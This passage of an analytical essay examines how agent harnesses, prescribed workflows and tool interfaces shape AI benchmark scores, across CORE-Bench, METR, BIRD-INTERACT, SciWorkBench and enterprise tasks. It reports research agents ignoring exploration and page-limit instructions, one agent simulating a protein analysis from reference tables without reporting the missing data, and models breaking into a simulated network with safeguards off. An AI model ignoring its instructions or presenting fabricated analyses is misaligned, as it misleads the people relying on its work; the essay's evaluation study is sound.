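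- BFCL treats any plain-text reply as the end of the run. UniACE ends a run only when the model calls a special function to submit its answer.

This is only one task, and all of these changed together, so nobody can tell which change mattered. But every item on the list affects when the model stops or what it does next, which are workflow decisions. Zhu and colleagues classify these decisions as part of the mechanism, and include planning procedures among the things a tester should fix.

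Here the rule conflicts with the critics' complaint. In UniACE, a model that would have kept searching unprompted and a model that needed the reminder can both find the headmistress. Their scores tie for the same reason that models X and Y tied once a tester made both reproduce the bug first. BFCL's harness isn't neutral either, because it offers the model an easy way to give up.

The effect extends to safety tests. UniACE moved Agent-SafetyBench, which measures how often an agent behaves safely, into its own harness, and Qwen2.5-72B's safety score fell from 37.3% to 22.9%. The paper suggests that the original harness had failed to parse some unsafe actions and so accidentally prevented them.

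### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor and colleagues report less erratic results. Their Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) covers nine models and nine benchmarks, and its first 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. On some benchmarks they ran the same models in two harnesses.

One set of comparisons tested a generalist harness against harnesses written for a particular benchmark. The specialized harness did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where an agent must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The generalist was cheaper in 20 of the 24. A change that helps nearly every model is mostly a *b* effect. It makes scores from different harnesses incomparable, as Zhu and colleagues complain, but it need not change how models rank within one harness.

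Models were tested on Online Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites, in two harnesses. SeeAct works from screenshots, while Browser-Use controls the browser through automation software. Claude models did better in Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, so using either harness for every model would have favored one company's models. Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost $1,577 and GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171, although their accuracies were two points apart.

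Everyone who uses a shared harness also gets its bugs. After paying for a round of τ-bench runs, the HAL team discovered that the harness they had taken from the benchmark's official code included real test tasks among its worked examples, and they threw out the results. If the whole field used a single harness, more people would be looking for such faults, but any they missed would affect everyone's scores.

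### Claude Code on CORE-Bench

HAL's plan depended on models and harnesses being only loosely coupled, so that one harness could serve many models. In December 2025, HAL's team reported a result in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that made them doubt this. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% with CORE-Agent, their standard harness for the benchmark. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, ran the same model in Claude Code and got 78%.

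| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Opus 4.1 is first of the four in one harness and last in the other. All four models come from Anthropic, so this can't be explained by a company's harness favoring its own models over a rival's. Each entry is a single run on 45 tasks, so Opus 4.1's loss of 9 points is only four tasks and could be bad luck, but luck can't plausibly explain Opus 4.5's gain of 16 tasks. Higher spending doesn't explain the gain either, since the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists the Claude Code run at $87 and the CORE-Agent runs that scored 42% at over $150.

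The team then checked Opus 4.5's failures by hand and raised its score to 95%, because the automatic grading had rejected correct answers reached in unexpected ways. They made this correction to the Claude Code run, so the uncorrected 78% is the right figure to compare with 42%.

They offer two possible explanations and don't choose between them. Anthropic may have trained its newer models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may hinder stronger ones. The second explanation would matter more for the critics' argument, because it would mean that a prescribed way of working had hidden a model's ability to find a better one.

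### METR's comparison

Two months later, another test of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code found almost no effect. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It normally uses one of two harnesses of its own, ReAct or Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe adds steps before each action, in which one copy of the model suggests a strategy, other copies propose actions and others rate the proposals.

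METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex with the same models in METR's own harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. It recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the data to judge how much chance affected the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, so neither was clearly better. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it was probably a little worse, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its result.

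These results don't establish that the harnesses are equally good. METR's measurements have wide margins of error and could miss a moderate difference. The researcher also used the ordinary GPT-5 instead of the version OpenAI had made especially for Codex. Both commercial harnesses are designed for a person to check in from time to time, but nobody does so in METR's tasks. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its run by offering further help, even though there was no user to respond.

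Still, the finding goes against a common complaint. A critic argued in *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* that METR misses much of the recent progress because it uses only its own harness, which the critic thought was almost certainly worse than the commercial ones. A reply under the post pointed out that METR had tested commercial harnesses as well as its own.

Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench by 36 points over CORE-Agent, but at METR it did no better than ReAct. The tasks differ, so any explanation is partly a guess, but the baseline harnesses differ too. CORE-Agent gives the model detailed instructions for reproducing a paper, while ReAct gives it very little direction. If Claude Code were the source of the improvement, it should have beaten ReAct as well. The results fit better with the idea that CORE-Agent was lowering Opus 4.5's score. HAL's team built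 CORE-Agent with smolagents, the library that Zhu and colleagues recommend for the common standard, but added the detailed instructions themselves.

In one of the METR runs, the harness also seems to have encouraged a poor decision. Claude Code's prompts tell the model to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Opus 4.5 wrote a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it instead of going back. METR suspects that the model is biased toward ticking items off and against unticking them. In a harness without a list, the same model might have started again.

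These effects also appear in newer models. On its page about the benchmark *Agents' Last Exam*, Snorkel AI, a company that helps fund such tests, lists results for MBABench 2.0, in which agents build financial models in spreadsheets. GPT-6 Astra passes 15.8% of the 101 tasks in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT. Claude Fable 5.1 passes 7.9% in Claude Code, so Astra beats Fable when run in Codex but ties with it when run in ChatGPT. Astra's two scores represent only 16 and 8 tasks, and chance may explain part of the difference.

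### Three quantities a tester may want

Running models in a common harness is a good way to measure how much the result would change if someone swapped only the model. A company choosing a model for its own harness needs this number, measured in that harness. Opus 4.1 beat Opus 4.5 by nine points in the CORE-Agent runs, but that result is useless to anyone who uses Claude Code. To support the broader claim that one model is the better agent, a tester would have to repeat the comparison in several quite different common harnesses and get the same order each time. The extra runs cost money, and HAL's team declined to run Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web even once because they expected a bill of about $20,000.

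A model's score in its best harness supports claims about what people can get out of the model. This score is useful to buyers of finished products and to anyone testing whether a model could do something dangerous, because a low score caused by a clumsy harness can make a model look safer than it is. On CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5 scores 78% and Opus 4.1 scores 51% when each runs in the better of the two harnesses for that model. But nobody can try every harness, so the best score found is only a lower limit, and it rises with the effort that engineers put in. METR already leans towards reporting best-harness scores. It reported Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, and its early measurements suggest that each model does better in the harness METR used for it.

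Reporting a model's highest score across several harnesses introduces a bias, because that score may be due to luck. A careful tester would choose the harness on practice tasks and report the score on different ones. Many current leaderboards don't search for the best harness and instead list each model in its maker's product. On a programming leaderboard from Snorkel AI, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, both running in Codex, hold the first two places, followed by Opus 5.5 in Claude Code. Each entry gives the harness's version number. These rankings show which product does best, but not how much of its score is due to the model.

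Neither score can support the claim that a model organizes its own work well. A high score in the best harness may reflect a plan that engineers wrote into that harness. To test the claim, the tester has to give the model a goal, general tools and a budget, and let it decide what to do first, what to check and when to stop. The model still needs a harness to pass its calls along and store the results. Zhu and colleagues' argument applies fully to that part, which should be the same for every model.

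A tester can hold the harness fixed and still let the model decide how to work, as long as the harness contains no plan. This only modestly changes what Zhu and colleagues hold fixed. Parsing and the format of the history stay fixed, while planning prompts, worked examples of how to search and advice to try another approach are removed from the harness. ReAct is close to this design, but UniACE is not.

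Memory is harder to classify, because a harness that preserves a model's reasoning also does its note-taking. Opus 4.5 did about as well on METR's tasks in a bare loop as in its maker's product, but GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed by 37 points between harnesses. A single measurement therefore can't serve as both the second quantity and the third, at least when a model has to remember what it learned several levels ago.

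## What do models do when the course of the work is left to them?

A model can organize its own work when the harness doesn't supply a plan, but its score is much easier to interpret beside its score on the same tasks with a plan. *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing both scores. It tests seven models on 600 database tasks, once under a set conversation protocol and once in a freer version where the model decides when to try a query, read the documentation or question the user.

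### Database requests with missing pieces

In each task, the model must write SQL, a language for querying and changing databases, to fulfill a user's request. One user wants a function that ranks a collection's artifacts by how urgently they need care. The user has in mind an Artifact Vulnerability Score, the product of two simpler scores. The documentation defines the simpler scores, but the researchers have deleted the entry that combines them. The model therefore has to ask the user what "urgent" means and how to calculate the score.

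The user asks a follow-up question about the top-ranked artifact only after the function passes its tests. A model must solve both parts to complete the task.

Twelve annotators adapted the tasks from an earlier benchmark in which every request was clear. They planted about four gaps per task. Some gaps are vague words, such as "elderly people" with no age given, and others are missing details, such as the number of decimal places. The annotators also deleted facts from the documentation, sometimes from the middle of a chain of definitions, as with the artifacts. They linked each planted gap to the part of the correct SQL that would fill it.

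The simulated user could ruin the test by giving the solution away, so Huo and colleagues have it reply in two stages. It first decides whether the question concerns a planted gap, is another reasonable question that the correct SQL can answer, or is out of bounds, such as a request for the solution. It then answers using the relevant piece of SQL or refuses. When Claude Haiku 4.5 played the user, the two stages reduced the share of out-of-bounds questions it mishandled from 67.4% to 4.6%.

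The researchers also had human experts play the user on 100 of the tasks. The seven models' success rates with the experts correlated at 0.84 with their rates under a two-stage GPT-4o user, and at 0.61 with their rates under an ordinary GPT-4o user. Seven models are too few for precise correlations, but the design looks sound.

### A set conversation and an open one

The two versions use the same requests and differ in the following ways:

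| | Set conversation | Open version |
|---|---|---|
| Database structure and documentation | In the prompt from the start | The model looks them up, at 0.5 or 1 unit each time |
| Trial queries | None | 1 unit each |
| Questions to the user | One per turn, up to the number of gaps plus three | 2 units each |
| Submissions | Two for each part | 3 units each |
| Order of work | Ask, submit, correct | The model decides |

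Even in the set conversation, which mainly fixes the order of the steps, the model still decides whether to ask questions, what to ask and when it has enough information.

In the open version, the budget is 6 + 2*m* + 2*p* units, where *m* is the number of planted gaps and *p* is the user's patience, normally 3. A task with four gaps therefore comes with 20 units. A careful model could use 3 units to read the database structure, all the column descriptions and all the definitions, and 8 more to ask about each gap. The remaining 9 would be enough for three submissions. If it asked seven questions, as the set conversation allows, it wouldn't have enough units left for both the reading and the two submissions that a complete task needs.

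### Two models gained and five lost

GPT-5 completed 52 of the 600 tasks in the set conversation and 102 in the open version, but most of the other models completed fewer in the open version. GPT-5's result alone would suggest that the protocol kept it from completing half the tasks it could do.

| Model | Both parts, set conversation | Both parts, open version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.67% | 17.00% |
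| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 8.33% | 9.17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.17% | 12.67% |
| DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 | 8.50% | 4.83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.33% | 10.33% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 10.83% | 4.17% |
| o3-mini | 15.83% | 8.50% |

The average fell from 11.8% to 9.5%. Each model ran each task once, so Sonnet 3.7's gain of five tasks may be luck. GPT-5's gain of 50 tasks and o3-mini's loss of 44 are too large to be luck. On a separate set of 300 tasks with simpler databases and a partly different group of models, six of seven models did worse in the open version.

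The size of the improvement also depended on the kind of task. For tasks that change a database, GPT-5's success rate on the first part rose from 25.4% to 58.4%, but for business analysis it rose only from 9.5% to 15.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 improved by almost 18 points on the database tasks and not at all on business analysis. Huo and colleagues point out that database changes tend to follow standard patterns, whereas analysis depends on the logic of a particular business.

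All seven models are at least a year old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. It is more interesting that GPT-5 solved the fewest first parts of any model in the set conversation and the most in the open version.

### More changed than the freedom to choose

Freedom alone may not explain GPT-5's gain, because the two versions also differ in information, tools and chances to retry.

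Retries are the most obvious alternative explanation. A failed submission returns an error or a failed test, which helps with the next attempt. The set conversation allows two attempts at each part, while GPT-5 made 4.1 submissions per task in the open version. GPT-5 never got past the first part in 71% of the tasks, so most of those submissions must have been repeated attempts at that part.

But o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted just as often as GPT-5 and did worse than in the set conversation. GPT-5 also gained less than any other model from the single correction that the set conversation allows, 0.67 points on the first part compared with 6.67 for Claude Sonnet 4. Extra attempts alone are therefore unlikely to have doubled GPT-5's score. The open version also lets a model run trial queries and look things up between attempts, which may be what helped GPT-5.

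The losses are also hard to interpret, because in the open version a model must pay for documentation that it gets free in the set conversation, and it must write its actions in a format the harness accepts. Qwen3-Coder produced 1.7 invalid actions per task and Claude Sonnet 4 1.4, while GPT-5 produced almost none. Some of Qwen3-Coder's loss may be due to a formatting problem like those in UniACE.

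Huo and colleagues suggest that models suit different styles of interaction because their training data and design differ. That may be true, but they didn't test it. Their experiment shows that changing the protocol, and everything else that changed with it, can change how models rank on the same requests.

### Where the models spent their budgets

In the open version, the models chose very different ways of working. o3-mini hardly investigated. It called the function that displays the database's structure an average of 0.34 times per task, so in at least about two thirds of the tasks it never called it. It mostly asked questions and submitted SQL. Qwen3-Coder did the opposite, averaging 9.5 trial queries, 0.6 questions and 1.6 submissions per task. Both did much worse than in the set conversation.

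GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the two best models in the open version, tended to read and ask questions early and try out SQL later. GPT-5 used about two thirds of its budget on submissions, so they weren't especially sparing.

Huo and colleagues conclude that models prefer trial and error to systematic reading, even though it uses more of their budget. They report that questions and submissions, the two actions that each use the most budget, made up 60.87% of all actions. But in their counts for the 600 tasks, these two make up only about 32% of actions, though they account for about 63% of the budget used. Just over half of the actions were running or submitting SQL, so the models did rely heavily on trial and error.

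That complaint doesn't apply to questions, however, because the models asked too few of them and tested too many guesses instead. The annotators planted gaps that a model can fill only by asking. Each task had about four gaps, but the models asked only about 1.4 questions per task. When the researchers examined 50 failures, they traced more than 80% of the errors to gaps that the model hadn't cleared up.

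The researchers also found that models that used more of their actions for submissions did better (a correlation of 0.41), and those that used more for trial queries did worse (−0.52). With seven models, correlations of this size could easily arise by chance. o3-mini is also a clear exception to the first correlation, since more than half of its actions were submissions but it did not do well.

### Borrowed questions and a more patient user

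GPT-5 writes SQL well but did badly in the set conversation, so Huo and colleagues suspected that its questions were the problem. To test this, they gave it the questions that Qwen3-Coder and o3-mini had asked, along with the user's answers, and had it write the final SQL. It did significantly better than it had with its own questions.

GPT-5 wrote the SQL in both cases and only the information differed, so it was evidently losing tasks because it failed to find things out. Yet it asked only 1.1 questions per task in the open version, where it did best. It may have compensated by looking things up and testing its guesses, but we can't tell from the borrowed conversations, because they come from the other protocol.

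In another experiment the researchers varied the user's patience from 0 to 7, with each extra point permitting one more question in the set conversation. Claude Sonnet 3.7 improved steadily as the limit rose. The researchers compared such gains with the model's score on a version of the tasks without gaps. They propose an "interaction test-time scaling law", which a model satisfies if enough turns bring it up to that score. This law is a standard that a model may or may not meet, since more turns won't necessarily help.

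In the open version, each point of user patience adds two units to the model's budget, and the model can spend them on anything. So a higher score with a more patient user may come from better questions, more reading or another submission. Huo and colleagues describe the normal budget as a stress test and plan to try the tasks without a budget.

### Choosing a method that suits the data

The open version still offers only nine actions. *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives agents laboratory data, a computer without internet access and a scientific question, but doesn't prescribe how to analyze the data. Its 98 tasks, selected from 647 candidates, cover biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. In one, the agent receives measurements of ruthenium oxide catalysts and five possible explanations of why some last longer than others. It must decide which measurements to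 analyze and which explanation fits them best.

GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex scored highest at 57.38 out of 100, just ahead of Opus 5 in Claude Code at 57.31. Zhang and colleagues ran four models in both harnesses, and the scores again depended on the pairing of model and harness. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 14 points higher in Claude Code, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 15 points higher in Codex.

Some of the traces contain plainly bad decisions about method. In a magnetism task, the measurements trace one curve as the field rises and another as it falls. Agents knew about this effect, but some ignored the order of the measurements and so failed to separate the two curves. In crystallography, an implausible structure suggests that an early assumption may be wrong, but agents tended to keep refining the structure because their code ran and produced files.

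Another agent was supposed to analyze proteins from mass-spectrometry data, but the raw files were missing. It should have reported that the available data couldn't support the analysis, but it built a simulated one from reference tables. A benchmark that prescribed each step would probably not have revealed this mistake.

Zhang and colleagues offer these cases as illustrations and don't estimate how common each failure is. One case also casts doubt on the test. According to the paper, each computer came with all the software its task required, yet in an electron-microscopy task the agent found essential tools missing, failed to install them and improvised a substitute. The agent should have admitted that the substitute was inadequate, but it didn't have a free choice between the standard method and its own.

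Scores are weaker evidence about choice than traces are, because scoring can determine much of the method even when the task leaves it open. In the catalyst task, the agent is supposed to select its own analyses, but 30 of the 100 points are for particular numbers, such as a ratio of 64.41668 that must be right to within half a percent. Choosing the right explanation and reporting it consistently earns 5 points directly. An agent that picked different but equally informative measurements could lose many points.

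GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex was both the judge and the top scorer. Zhang and colleagues removed the agents' names from the material it graded, but a model can still give higher scores to work in its own style. The 0.07-point lead is therefore weak evidence that this combination performed best.

### Giving up a good idea too soon

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) left still more to the agent. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to write a paper on it good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each run had six days, including a one-day extension, and a $3,000 budget for using the model. The agent also had a computer, web access and a separate budget for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would. On a scale from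 1 to 6, one paper got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The original authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested those ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data and dropped them when the results were disappointing. One agent had to devise a way to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a model has seen. It rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

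Some invented numbers show why such a test should change little. Suppose an idea has one chance in three of being right, and a small test confirms 40% of right ideas and 5% of wrong ones. After one failed test, the chance that the idea is right is

(1/3 × 0.60) / (1/3 × 0.60 + 2/3 × 0.95) = 0.24.

It has fallen from 33% to 24%. A drop like that is seldom a good reason to abandon the idea when more than a hundred hours remain, and a larger test would usually be a better use of the time.

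The other agent made the opposite error. It had planned to spend 42 hours comparing three methods, but after the first showed some promise in a quick test, it settled on that method five hours in without trying the other two.

It's hard to prove that any of the abandoned ideas would have worked, but Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a model giving up on a method that was already known to work. Their organization, Epoch AI, asks models to invent a training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which human researchers published in 2026. In SDPO, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5.1 probably had the SDPO paper in its training data. It began to implement the method but gave up after several negative results, instead of suspecting its own implementation as a more persistent agent would have.

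### Is the bottleneck the idea or the execution?

These two evaluations seem to give conflicting results about what agents are good at. Kirgis and colleagues report that the agents completed all of the engineering, including reviewing the literature, repairing crashing machines and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven collaborators had wrongly predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. If the agents could do the engineering but their papers still failed, their weakness must be in choosing what to do.

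Owen and Bye also found problems with execution. They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on the chips used for training, without internet access. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement. Sol's produced 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training. The part of Sol's method that followed the task's rules achieved 15% of SDPO's gain when measured after similar amounts of time. Sol had mostly adapted existing techniques.

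A model can evidently have the right approach and still fail to make it work, so the problem isn't simply a shortage of ideas. GPT-6 Astra showed signs of knowing SDPO and based its method on a partial copy of it, but still fell short of the published result. Fable 5 didn't match the result either, even though the researchers gave it the original paper to read.

The disagreement is partly about words. Kirgis and colleagues use "engineering" to mean getting programs to run and experiments to finish. To carry out a research idea, a model must also choose settings, judge whether a bad result comes from a bug and decide how long to persist. These are also workflow decisions, though smaller ones than choosing an approach. Fable 5.1's failure with SDPO could count as poor execution of a known idea or as a poor decision to drop it, and we can't tell from the score which description is right.

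Neither evaluation fairly measures how agents compare with people in general. Epoch AI picked a human success after the fact, and most human teams with the same computing time would probably find nothing as good. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The team also disclosed that some core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. Its members disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or judgment, or couldn't abandon a conclusion once they had reached it.

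The design may also have encouraged one of the failures, turning a string of failed tests into a negative finding. Kirgis and colleagues required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that they had no good answer. Still, the agent had the time and money to go back to the question first.

### Instructions that the agents ignored

Kirgis and colleagues had seen agents commit too early in trial runs, so they required the agent to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a second copy of the model judged that it had explored enough. Both agents still settled on their main approach well ahead of their own schedules.

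A model given section-by-section instructions in a prompt may not follow them, especially over several days. The agents acknowledged the rules on exploration early in the run and ignored them later. They also exceeded the nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected both papers without review. To compare a prescribed run with a free one, a tester has to check the trace to confirm that the model followed the prescribed workflow, or build a harness that enforces it.

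Criticism didn't change the agents' course either. Another copy of the model reviewed each draft as a conference referee would, and across fifteen rounds of revision it never recommended acceptance. It found many of the same faults as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They could have started again by handing the question to a fresh copy that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but they rarely did.

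The agents also misjudged their budgets. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, and one agent declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. To check whether the harness caused these problems, the researchers gave one of the questions to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and had only a few hundred dollars of that left for writing. It found realistic data to test its ideas on, a clear improvement, but its experiments were again too small and its paper contributed nothing new.

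The second run makes it unlikely that the first harness caused all of these failures. A bug in that harness forced 14 restarts in one run and 5 in the other, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time. Despite the difference in restarts, the two runs failed in much the same way.

### A network with no planned route

The best counterexample to these failures comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes a simulated company network that models had to break into without human help. The institute had built an earlier network around a 32-step attack. The new one, Zero Energy, has stronger defenses, and its designers deliberately planted no way in, so models had to find their own.

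GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The conditions favored the attacker in some respects. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching, the models ran without their usual safeguards, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

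Even so, 23 successes in 23 completed runs are strong evidence that these models can find a workable approach and carry it out, since success requires both. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are less informative, because a model can fail to get in either by never finding a good approach or by carrying one out badly.

The obvious explanation for the contrast with the research tests is that the Astra models are newer. GPT-5.6 Sol also did poorly on both research evaluations, and its successors may be better researchers. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) provides some evidence for this. It tested models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and the models had to gather the context themselves. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65%, whereas AI had failed every task in an earlier attempt by one of the organization's researchers.

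But the age of the models can't be the whole explanation. GPT-6 Astra broke into the network in every completed run, yet it fell short of SDPO when it apparently remembered how the method works.

The kind of feedback may matter more. A model trying to enter a network often learns quickly whether a step has given it new access, and it can drop an approach that fails. In research, a disappointing result may mean that the idea is wrong, that there are too few data or that the code has a bug, and the agents repeatedly concluded that the idea was wrong. The agents in SciWorkBench had a related problem, because code that runs without errors can look like progress even when the analysis is wrong. None of these evaluations varied the clarity of the feedback while keeping the task the same, so this explanation is a guess.

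## What changes when a model can choose or write its own tools?

An agent with a command line, like those in SciWorkBench, can write a program when it lacks the one it needs. The shop agent in τ-bench has fifteen functions and can't do a job that those functions don't cover. Other tool interfaces fall between these two or go beyond them in how many decisions they leave to the model.

| Interface | What the designer supplies | What the model decides |
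|---|---|---|
| Short function list | The few functions that the tasks need | Which function to call, when, and with what inputs |
| Large catalogue | Hundreds or thousands of functions and a way to search them | Also what to search for and which functions to use |
| Command line or code interpreter | A computer with access to the data | Also how to carry out each operation |
| No tools yet | A description of the work | Also which tools should exist and how they behave |

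When the catalogue of tools is large, a separate search program usually matches the user's request against the tool descriptions and passes the closest few to the model, so the model never decides what to look for. In *ToolOmni*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write its own searches over a catalogue of more than 10,000 tools and to pick a set before using any of them. On a 100-point measure of how highly the right tools were ranked, it averaged 80.4, compared with 77.8 for the best competing method. The gain is small, and the extra training may explain it just as well as the freedom to search.

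A catalogue of tools can also be incomplete. In *SciToolAgent-Evo*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote 900 tasks around some 500 scientific tools. The agent doesn't know about some of these tools, so it has to notice when one is missing and describe what it needs. They criticize earlier scientific benchmarks for naming the required tools in the task text. In their own benchmark, only the easiest tasks name the tools, and the hardest give just a research goal. GPT-5.4-mini in a ReAct loop answered 71.3% of the easiest tasks correctly and 19.7% of the hardest.

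Longer chains of tools could account for the whole drop, without any failure to choose tools. The easiest tasks need one or two tools, and the hardest need five to ten. If the model has the same chance of getting each tool right, going from an average of 1.5 tools to 7.5 would lower its success rate from 0.713 to 0.713⁵, or about 0.18.

### Refunding overdue orders

Suppose a shop asks an agent to refund all overdue orders. If the agent has the functions `list_overdue_orders` and `refund_order`, it can infer from their names that it should call the first, then call the second for each result. Whoever wrote the functions has already decided what counts as overdue and which orders to leave out.

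In a large catalogue, a search for "overdue" might also find `list_overdue_invoices`, which lists customers who owe the shop money. The model then has to work out which kind of overdue the shop means.

Suppose the agent instead has a code interpreter and the shop's database, and 200 orders have not arrived by their promised delivery date. Customers canceled 30 of them before paying, and staff have already refunded another 12, so the agent should make 158 refunds. It will make 200 if it looks only at the dates and doesn't check the payment records first. A model that does check may also try one refund before making the rest, or compare the total with the shop's accounts afterwards.

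With the two functions, both models would have made 158 refunds, because whoever wrote `list_overdue_orders` had already excluded the other 42 orders. A tester has to use the database instead of the functions to find out which model would have checked the payment records.

If the agent starts with no tools, it also has to decide what to build. It could write a refund function that blocks duplicate refunds, which would protect the shop from the agent's own later mistakes.

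### The same tasks with ready-made tools and with a terminal

Researchers at ServiceNow, a business-software company, ran the largest 2026 comparison, *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026). They tested agents on 729 tasks across three business platforms: ServiceNow's own, GitLab and ERPNext. One agent had ready-made functions published through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard format for offering a model a list of named functions. Another had a terminal and could send any request to the platform's API, the interface through which programs read and change its data.

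| Model | Ready-made tools, all 729 tasks | Terminal, all 729 tasks | Ready-made tools, 444 feasible tasks | Terminal, 444 feasible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9% | 72.7% | 51.6% | 72.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% | 78.7% | 60.0% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 38.8% | 73.5% | 59.9% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 77.5% | 56.8% | 78.3% |

Every model did about twice as well with the terminal as with the fixed list of functions. Roughly 70% of that gap comes from 285 tasks for which the list had no suitable function, so most of it has nothing to do with planning. For example, one agent that had to order an iPad Pro found it in the catalogue but had no function for placing an order, so it filed a support ticket instead.

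On the other 444 tasks, the terminal still led by 15 to 22 points. Some of these tasks were barely feasible with the ready-made tools, because a function may accept only a handful of the dozens of fields the platform accepts.

Bechard and colleagues then replaced the list with a single function that sends any request to the platform, and gave the agent no terminal or files. Sonnet 4.6 scored 73.5% and Opus 4.6 scored 79.2%, slightly above their terminal results and at roughly a quarter of the cost. So the advantage came from being able to send any request, with or without a terminal.

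The number of functions a benchmark provides is a poor guide to how much it restricts the way a model works. ServiceNow had 83 narrow functions, and the models completed 11.5% to 18.5% of its tasks. ERPNext had only seven, but these were general functions for creating, reading and updating any kind of record, and the models completed 55.6% to 68.9% of its tasks. The researchers used free, publicly available function lists without improving them, so a better list would probably narrow the gap.

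A smaller model, Qwen-3.6-27B, trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro by 5 points with the ready-made tools and by 23 with the terminal. This fits the critics' view that a fixed interface hides differences between models. The gap is smaller with the ready-made tools partly because no model can pass a task that those tools don't support. The terminal also requires a model to write correct requests, which takes technical skill as well as planning. Among the four larger models, scores spanned about six points with either interface.

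### The same abilities in a different form

When different sets of tools give an agent nearly the same abilities, their form matters much less for success. In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) had three models try to fix 65 software bugs, with ten attempts at each bug for each of six sets of tools. One set was a bare command line. Others added small editing tools or a search in plain language, and one let the model write only Python. Each model's success rate was similar with all six sets.

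The models did work differently, however. With Python they took up to 41.6% fewer steps, because they could combine several operations in one script. With the plain-language search they read a wider range of files, but their final fixes were hardly more varied. The editing tools made the weakest model, Qwen3Coder-30B, more dependable, raising its chance of fixing a bug nine times out of nine from 2.0% to 9.4%. In most of these comparisons, the average success rate alone would not have revealed the change in how the model worked.

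Smaller models can be sensitive even to how the same actions are presented. In *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, Shi, Pang and Li (2026) presented the same permitted actions either as named functions or as text commands. Qwen3-14B completed 56.7% of simulated household tasks with commands and 20.1% with functions, but in a simulated web shop it did 4.9 points better with functions. DeepSeek-v4-Flash, a stronger model, scored above 95% on the household tasks either way. Since both formats allowed the same actions, a performance gap between a terminal and a function list isn't always due to the terminal's greater freedom.

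*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) compares a function list, which describes every operation to the model, with a command line, which relies on what the model has already learned about programs such as git. The only task was a small change to an online code repository, and 3 of 19 runs failed with each interface. Git is very familiar to language models, so the result may not carry over to an obscure program. Agents also often ignored the interface they were supposed to use.

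### Writing code against office services

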